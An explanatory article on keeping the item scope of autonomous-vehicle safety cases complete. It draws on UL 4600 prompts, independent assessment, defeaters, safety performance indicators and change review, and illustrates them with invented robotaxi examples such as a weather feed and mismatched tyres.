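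A team can still estimate how much it has missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two groups list a taxi's safety-related data suppliers without consulting each other. One finds 40 and the other 36, with 30 on both lists. The second group found three quarters of the first group's list. If it also found three quarters of all the suppliers, there are 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 in total. The groups have named 46 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to overlook the same suppliers, which is likely if they work from the same diagram.

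### Prompt lists

UL 4600 lists many topics that a team might forget. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the standard covers all the "Did you think of that?" things to consider. The first edition has 281 pages, and its topics range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

Each prompt in UL 4600 is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and teams have more freedom to deviate from the lower grades. The standard requires teams to consider updating their field measurements when they assess a software update, but only highly recommends metrics for safety culture. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a further label, "pitfall". According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a safety case can leave out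 topics that do not apply to the vehicle.

Prompts are good at catching problems that somebody has already met or imagined elsewhere. According to UL's list of changes, the third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident. The Cruise crash, in which the car set off again after the impact, happened about six months later.

Prompts are less likely to catch a dependency that exists in only one company's vehicle. UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add their own items to the lists.

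A long list also encourages box-ticking. Suppose one prompt is "What happens if the vehicle loses external data?" The team writes "the taxi stops if the weather feed drops out" and moves on. That answer covers a missing report but not one that arrives on time with hour-old rain data. Such an answer would be harder to give if the team had to list the component, each way its data could be wrong, and the evidence that the taxi can handle it.

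Koopman also told Mobility Engineering that teams only have to do "the stuff that matters". That keeps the work manageable, but a team that wrongly believes the weather feed doesn't matter will skip the prompts that could have corrected that belief.

### Independent assessment

Conformance to UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and traceable, and experts within the development team judged its technical content. Under the second edition, an independent organisation examines both the form and the technical substance, according to the blog post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*.

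An exclusion from the item scope can be fully documented and still be unjustified. If the claim "the weather feed is not safety-related" has a test report attached, it will pass an audit of form, but an assessor who reads the report for substance may notice that the testers never tried an outdated forecast.

The assessor may work for the same company if they are independent of the developers, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. In-house assessors know the architecture and can easily get documents, but they may share their colleagues' assumptions about what counts as part of the vehicle. Outside assessors are more likely to ask naive questions, but they depend on the documents they receive.

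Either kind of assessor can check the scope without relying on the diagram. They can record everything the taxi's computers receive during a day of service, list the senders, and compare them with the item scope. Any sender missing from the scope needs an explanation. The recording won't reveal influences that send no messages, such as training data or a clock that two sensors share.

The public learns little from an assessment. The assessment report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard but not what the case contains, and a company does not have to announce that it conforms. A city that hosts robotaxis could know that an assessor had approved the safety case but not whether the case covered the weather feed.

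### Looking for reasons to doubt an exclusion

Prompts and assessors are mostly used to check what a team has done. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, also requires the team to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim in its own case might be false. Chen and colleagues, who used the method for their framework with Wayve, explain that the team must either address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

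Suppose the taxi's developers want to exclude the weather feed because a rain sensor on the windscreen also reports to the ODD monitor. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The weather feed is not safety-related |
| Reason | The rain sensor detects heavy rain whatever the feed reports |
| Defeater | The sensor detects rain only once the taxi is in it, when there may be nowhere safe to stop |
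| Test | With the feed fixed at "dry", the taxi drives into 200 simulated cloudbursts. It reaches a safe place in 188 and stops in a traffic lane, on a bridge or in an underpass, in 12 |
| Resolution | The defeater is correct, so the feed belongs in the item scope |

The team then sets a requirement for the feed, such as a maximum report age of ten minutes. If a report is older or forecasts heavy rain, the taxi avoids routes where it could not stop safely. The route planner now also needs the weather report, so the team has to trace the dependencies again.

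Even if the taxi had reached a safe place in all 200 cloudbursts, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The team would still have had to decide whether that was low enough, given how often cloudbursts happen, and record the residual risk.

A team can use defeaters only to doubt claims it has made. This weakness is particularly serious for item scope, because most omitted components are missing from the safety case without any claim that they are harmless. To use defeaters on its scope, a team should therefore write a claim, with a reason, for every known component it leaves out, although this still doesn't cover components nobody knows about.

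The people who made a claim may also be poor at attacking it. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems. Outsiders can help. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) published the top nine levels of a template argument and invited readers to send them defeaters. But a template doesn't cover a particular taxi's weather feed, so only people with access to the finished safety case can challenge that exclusion.

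### Measuring claims on the road

Once the vehicle is in service, the developer can check the safety case's claims against what happens. UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) for this purpose. Each SPI belongs to a specific claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the limit.

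*Lagging* indicators count harm and other past events, such as crashes. *Leading* indicators measure earlier signs of trouble. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, suggests measuring how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects turn up in maintenance. The count of joint sensor failures could expose a shared clock that is missing from the dependency diagram.

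An SPI can also reveal a dependency that engineers would not think of as data. Suppose a safety case claims that the taxis stop before the line at crossings, with a limit of one overshoot in 1,000 stops. The company fits 40 of its 500 taxis with a different brand of tyre that is 1 per cent larger in circumference. Between position fixes, the localisation software estimates distance by counting wheel turns, so after 30 metres these taxis are 30 centimetres further forward than the software calculates.

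| Taxis | Stops per day | Overshoots per day | Overshoots per 1,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with the new tyres | 12,000 | 72 | 6 |
| 460 with the old tyres | 138,000 | 69 | 0.5 |
| All 500 | 150,000 | 141 | 0.94 |

The fleet as a whole stays within the limit. Engineers find only after dividing the data by tyre type that 40 taxis exceed it six times over. They then discover that localisation depends on a tyre size in a configuration file, which in turn depends on the tyres technicians fit at the depot. The file and the fitted tyres both belong in the item scope. UL 4600 helps because it requires configuration management to link SPI data to the configuration item they come from, but the company would still have to treat the tyres as part of the configuration.

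The example also shows why leading indicators are useful. The excess is obvious after one day, whereas the company might wait years before there are enough injuries to show a pattern.

The company also needs to measure overshoots independently of the localisation software, such as with a camera image of the line. If it used the software's own estimate of where each taxi stopped, it would record the software's error as a correct stop. A detector likewise can't count the pedestrians it misses. The National Academies warn that even software designed to detect unfamiliar objects may fail on objects that differ from known ones in a way the training data did not include.

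Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, which check whether the SPIs themselves are working. Three of them are useful for item scope:

- An SPI for a high-level claim fails, but none of those for the claims below it do. In the tyre example, the taxis overshoot although the wheel sensors pass every check.
- A loss occurs without any warning from the lower-level SPIs.
- The same SPI fails again after the company has responded to the first failure.

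Ratiu and colleagues treat the first pattern as a sign that the safety case needs more low-level SPIs. The same pattern is also a reason to look for an unlisted component. The third pattern resembles Waymo's recurring problem with closed freeway lanes.

Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated the meta-SPIs in practice. Three of them work for the software company CARIAD or another Volkswagen subsidiary, so they know the industry's constraints. They acknowledge that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an SPI, and that a leading indicator may not give the company enough time to prevent a loss.

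### Reviewing changes

A scope that was complete at launch can become incomplete even if nobody changes the component concerned. UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates. Wagner and Carlan go further and recommend a "live" safety case, which links to the latest test results and automatically identifies which parts of the argument a change affects. They concede that building one is time-consuming, and their employer, Edge Case Research, sells help with it, including a catalogue of SPIs and tools.

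A simpler rule would catch many of the same problems:

1. Before a change reaches the fleet, update the dependency diagram, trace it again and compare the result with the previous one.
2. Review every new component and every new arrow.
3. Reopen every exclusion, rating and removed arrow whose written reason mentions the part that changed.

Suppose the taxi has a cabin microphone that passengers use only to choose music, so it is out of scope. An update then lets the planner use the microphone to detect sirens and make way for fire engines. The microphone hasn't changed, but its new connection to the planner brings it into scope, together with the software that filters its signal.

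The review now has to consider what that filter does. It was built to help the taxi understand the passenger by suppressing background noise, which includes sirens. The music player may also come into scope, because loud music can drown out a siren. The music does this through the air, so the team will find the problem only by looking for influences other than messages between components.

Step 3 is necessary because some changes leave the diagram unchanged. If the developers retrain the detector, the trace will usually mark the same components as before. But the team may have removed the arrow from the map to the planner because the old detector exposed 99 per cent of map errors. The new detector might be better at finding pedestrians and worse at finding lane lines, so the team has to measure that share again.

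The rule may be impractical for a map that changes every night, so a carmaker could approve automatic checks for routine edits in advance, such as rejecting any speed limit that rises by more than 20 kilometres an hour. People would then review only changes to how the mapping company surveys roads or formats the data, or to how the car uses the data.

The rule also works only for changes the developer knows about. A weather company might replace its forecasting model without telling its customers. The taxi operator can require notice of such changes in the contract and, in case the notice never comes, use an SPI that compares forecasts with the rain its taxis encounter.

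### What frameworks and laws ask

Recent frameworks require a safety case to continue after launch, but they define its boundary differently. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for automated driving, particularly at Levels 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching document that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. By their account, it treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation.

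Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) compare ISO/TS 5083 with UL 4600 in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* and recommend using both. They write that a safety case under ISO/TS 5083 shows that specific features are acceptably safe in specific environments, and that the specification stresses monitoring after deployment and includes cybersecurity. For item scope, UL 4600 is the better starting point because its item includes support outside the vehicle, while ISO/TS 5083 adds cybersecurity.

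The top claim of the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework is about the "autonomous driver", the system that drives the vehicle, not the whole vehicle. Three arguments support it: the organisation has a sound safety culture, it engineered the system rigorously, and it deals with hazards it discovers in operation. Because the driver receives data from the vehicle's sensors and sends commands to its actuators, Wagner and Carlan recommend formal interfaces between the driver's safety case and the vehicle's, stating what each assumes and guarantees. Without these, both cases could omit a camera because each team expects the other to cover it.

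Legal requirements may concern the vehicle's performance rather than the argument for its safety. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles in the EU. Wagner and Carlan say it sets explicit performance requirements and guides the choice of test scenarios for the ODD. They write that companies in the United States must meet licensing requirements and follow specific safety standards and testing protocols. They had not yet adapted their framework to either set of rules, so following the framework does not establish compliance with either.

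Passing performance tests doesn't show that the item scope is complete. A self-driving taxi that relies on a weather feed could pass every required test in the rain even if its safety case never mentions the feed, provided the feed was accurate on the day. The tests would show that the taxi can cope with rain, but not that anyone is responsible for keeping the forecasts current.

UL 4600 does not close this gap for regulators, because it doesn't require a developer to show them the safety case. An authority with the legal power could request the list of components the developer considered and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. This list would be much shorter than the safety case, and a fire service or road authority could check it for mistakes in its own field.
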